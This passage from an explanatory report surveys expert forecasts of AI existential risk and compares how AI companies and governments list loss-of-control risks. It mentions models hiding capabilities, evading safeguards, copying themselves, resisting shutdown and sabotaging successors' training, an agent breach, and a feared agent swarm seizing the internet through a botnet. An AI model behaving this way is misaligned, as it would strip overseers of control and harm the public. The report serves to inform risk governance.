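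Self-selection can have a much larger effect when people choose to attend an event because of its topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience at a Harvard discussion of the subject. Before the event, their median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. The audience answered more than two years after the researchers and saw slightly different wording, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

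Wording alone can greatly change survey answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, though the two events sound almost the same. They also cite a study in which college graduates gave far lower estimates of existential risk from AI if they first saw examples of very unlikely events. Answers to different versions of that study's question differed by a factor of nearly a million.

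Specialists and skilled forecasters also disagree about the danger from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament that brought specialists and superforecasters together and encouraged them to persuade one another. According to Longterm Wiki, the specialists gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and the superforecasters 1 percent. They differed most over AI, and few people changed their minds. The specialists knew more about the dangers, while the superforecasters had better forecasting records, but only on questions that resolve within a few years.

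*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent and attributed about 3 points of that to AI. They therefore saw AI as the largest single threat to human survival, but the AI figure doesn't separate takeover from other ways AI could kill nearly everyone.

Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual mistakes. When a crowd estimates the weight of an ox, some people guess too high and others too low, and someone can weigh the ox to check the average. Forecasters have no past AI takeover to check their guesses against, and if they all share a mistaken assumption about how advanced AI will behave, adding more forecasters won't correct it.

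## What companies and governments list as the risks

AI companies and governments have to decide which dangers to test for and which should delay a product, and many have published their choices. Unlike forecasts, these documents contain few probabilities, but they show which dangers institutions have promised to act on.

### The documents side by side

Three leading developers have written frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

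OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements. It refers mainly to California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is not binding. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, is official guidance.

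| Document | Is loss of control listed, and how? | What triggers action | What stands beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned AI that makes a global catastrophe much more likely | Systems with wide access, heavy reliance on them and some capacity for subterfuge | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), automated research |
| OpenAI's own framework | In part, under AI self-improvement and several "research" topics | "High" and "Critical" levels of capability | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
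| OpenAI's legal framework | Yes, as inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Three tiers of autonomy and stealth, mostly exploratory | Cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes, as a misaligned model that undermines human control | Reasoning good enough to get round oversight, also exploratory | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research |
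| EU code | Yes, in nearly the same words as OpenAI's legal framework | The developer must assess the risk and find it acceptable before release | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, as a model evading its developer's or user's control | A possible incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage; developers must also report serious incidents | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI |
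| International report | Yes, as systems outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | None, since it reviews evidence | Misuse including weapons, unreliable systems, effects on jobs and human autonomy |
| China's framework | Yes, as AI escaping human control | No fixed capability threshold | Technical flaws, misuse including weapons, social effects |

Every row includes some form of loss of control, along with weapons. But "loss of control" often covers events much milder than a takeover. OpenAI's legal framework includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An agent that stole a billion dollars could qualify, even if engineers switched it off the next morning.

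OpenAI made loss of control a separate category in the document it wrote for regulators, but not in its own framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the framework's research topics include whether a model can hide its capabilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent a shutdown. The law may therefore have led OpenAI to give the danger more prominence than it had chosen to on its own.

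China's strongest recent language on AI risk comes from outside the safety framework. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay shows what the Party is willing to print, but it doesn't require Chinese companies to do anything.

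### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's document describes a route to takeover more fully than the other companies' documents do. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where models could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe. This closely resembles the early steps in Cotra's account of a hidden operation inside an AI company. Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to make a strong case that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. It also uses "alignment" fairly narrowly, treating it in its plans as separate from security and from the safeguards that limit misuse.

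Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists misalignment in high-stakes settings as its first threat and devotes more than sixty pages to it. Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. One limitation it lists is that models may be better at covert action, or at recognising tests, than it believes.

Another threshold concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. The policy illustrates the second condition with a normal year in which training uses three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient:

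Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale

Year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective scale

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document from the day before said the company's newest model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the investor filing relied on what Anthropic expected from future models. An expected doubling is weaker evidence than an observed one, but waiting to observe it could leave little time to respond.

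Anthropic does not have to stop when a model meets the threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has a model that meets the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, its main new obligation is to get an outside review whenever a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information.

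Anthropic's policy addresses human power grabs together with disobedient AI at the same threshold, where it expects AI to become most dangerous. It recommends controls strong enough to stop any malicious insider, even the company's chief executive, from causing a catastrophe. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed similar measures against AI-enabled coups.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

Astra was the first model to reach the top level of OpenAI's framework, and it did so for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for this ability.

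*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that if a model is rated "High" for cyber capability, OpenAI must protect against misuse when it releases the model. It probably must also protect against misalignment when it uses the model widely inside the company. The commentary notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to "Critical" capabilities.

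In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it strengthened its safeguards in August 2026 because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs of what Astra could do. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing. The next month OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. By then the company was devoting substantial resources to a danger that its main framework did not track as a category.

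The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Readers can learn little from a published framework about how many people carry it out.

### Amodei's three essays

Anthropic's Dario Amodei changed his advice considerably during 2026. In January, he asked readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He covered five kinds of risk, which Quartz lists in this order: autonomy, misuse by individuals, misuse by states, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of rapid change. He criticised people who treated a conceptual argument about power-seeking as proof that AI would destroy humanity. He wanted limited rules until there was stronger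 evidence, and he called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June Amodei was calling for compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do.

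He warned in this essay that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He imagined agents as misaligned as those in the July incident but more capable. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. That would be a severe loss of control, but the damage would be below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and the outcome would be far less severe than permanent human disempowerment.

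Amodei said that models in 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world, so he did not support a slowdown then. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps.

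At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

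His remedies changed more than his list of dangers. In September he again named misuse and economic disruption alongside loss of control. But a speed limit on self-improvement and evaluators who inspect training would mainly help against systems that people can't understand or correct, and would do little for people who lose their jobs to AI.

### Too self-serving or too weak

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's November proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The September essay had won favourable responses from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the leading company.

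Other critics doubted the danger itself. In Scientific American's June article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained of a "hype train" about self-improvement. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought that AI writing more of Anthropic's code showed only that the technology was helpful. That is a fair reply to figures on how much code AI writes, but a weaker one to METR's November estimate, which measured how fast the models themselves were improving.

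In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised Amodei from the other side. He supported keeping liability and letting states pass their own laws, but thought even Anthropic's best practices were "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also thought Amodei gave no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, outside evaluators might document a failure but be unable to prevent it.

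On the day the November essay appeared, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause is better evidence than the essay that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, because delaying a product means giving up sales. But Anthropic had released its newest model only three weeks earlier, so the pause cost it less than one just before a launch would have.

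### Why the lists look alike

Companies may have more developed thresholds for misuse because it is easier to measure. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. To measure misuse, researchers can ask beginners to plan a laboratory procedure with and without a model and compare the results. Tests for takeover are harder to design because a model may recognise them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both describe their takeover thresholds as exploratory. This reflects the state of the tests and doesn't mean that either company thinks the danger is small. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to test for.

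Companies also have commercial reasons to shape these lists. Strict rules could protect a leading company's position, an argument Axios expected Anthropic's critics to make. But a firm loss-of-control threshold could block a profitable release, so a company also has reason to keep the threshold vague or include an exception. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Because these incentives conflict, neither a prominent warning nor a vague threshold is good evidence of what a company privately believes.

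The documents also influenced one another. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI then wrote its legal framework to comply with the Californian and European rules. The similarity between the dangers listed in the eight documents may therefore reflect the judgement of a fairly small group of people.

Most of these documents also deliberately leave out the most common harms. For example, a mistaken arrest or an invented court case falls far below SB 53's threshold. Anthropic says that its policy covers catastrophic risks and that it handles other concerns elsewhere, including in its rules for users. Such a list can show that an institution takes loss of control as seriously as a biological attack, but not that either matters more than the errors and frauds the list excludes.
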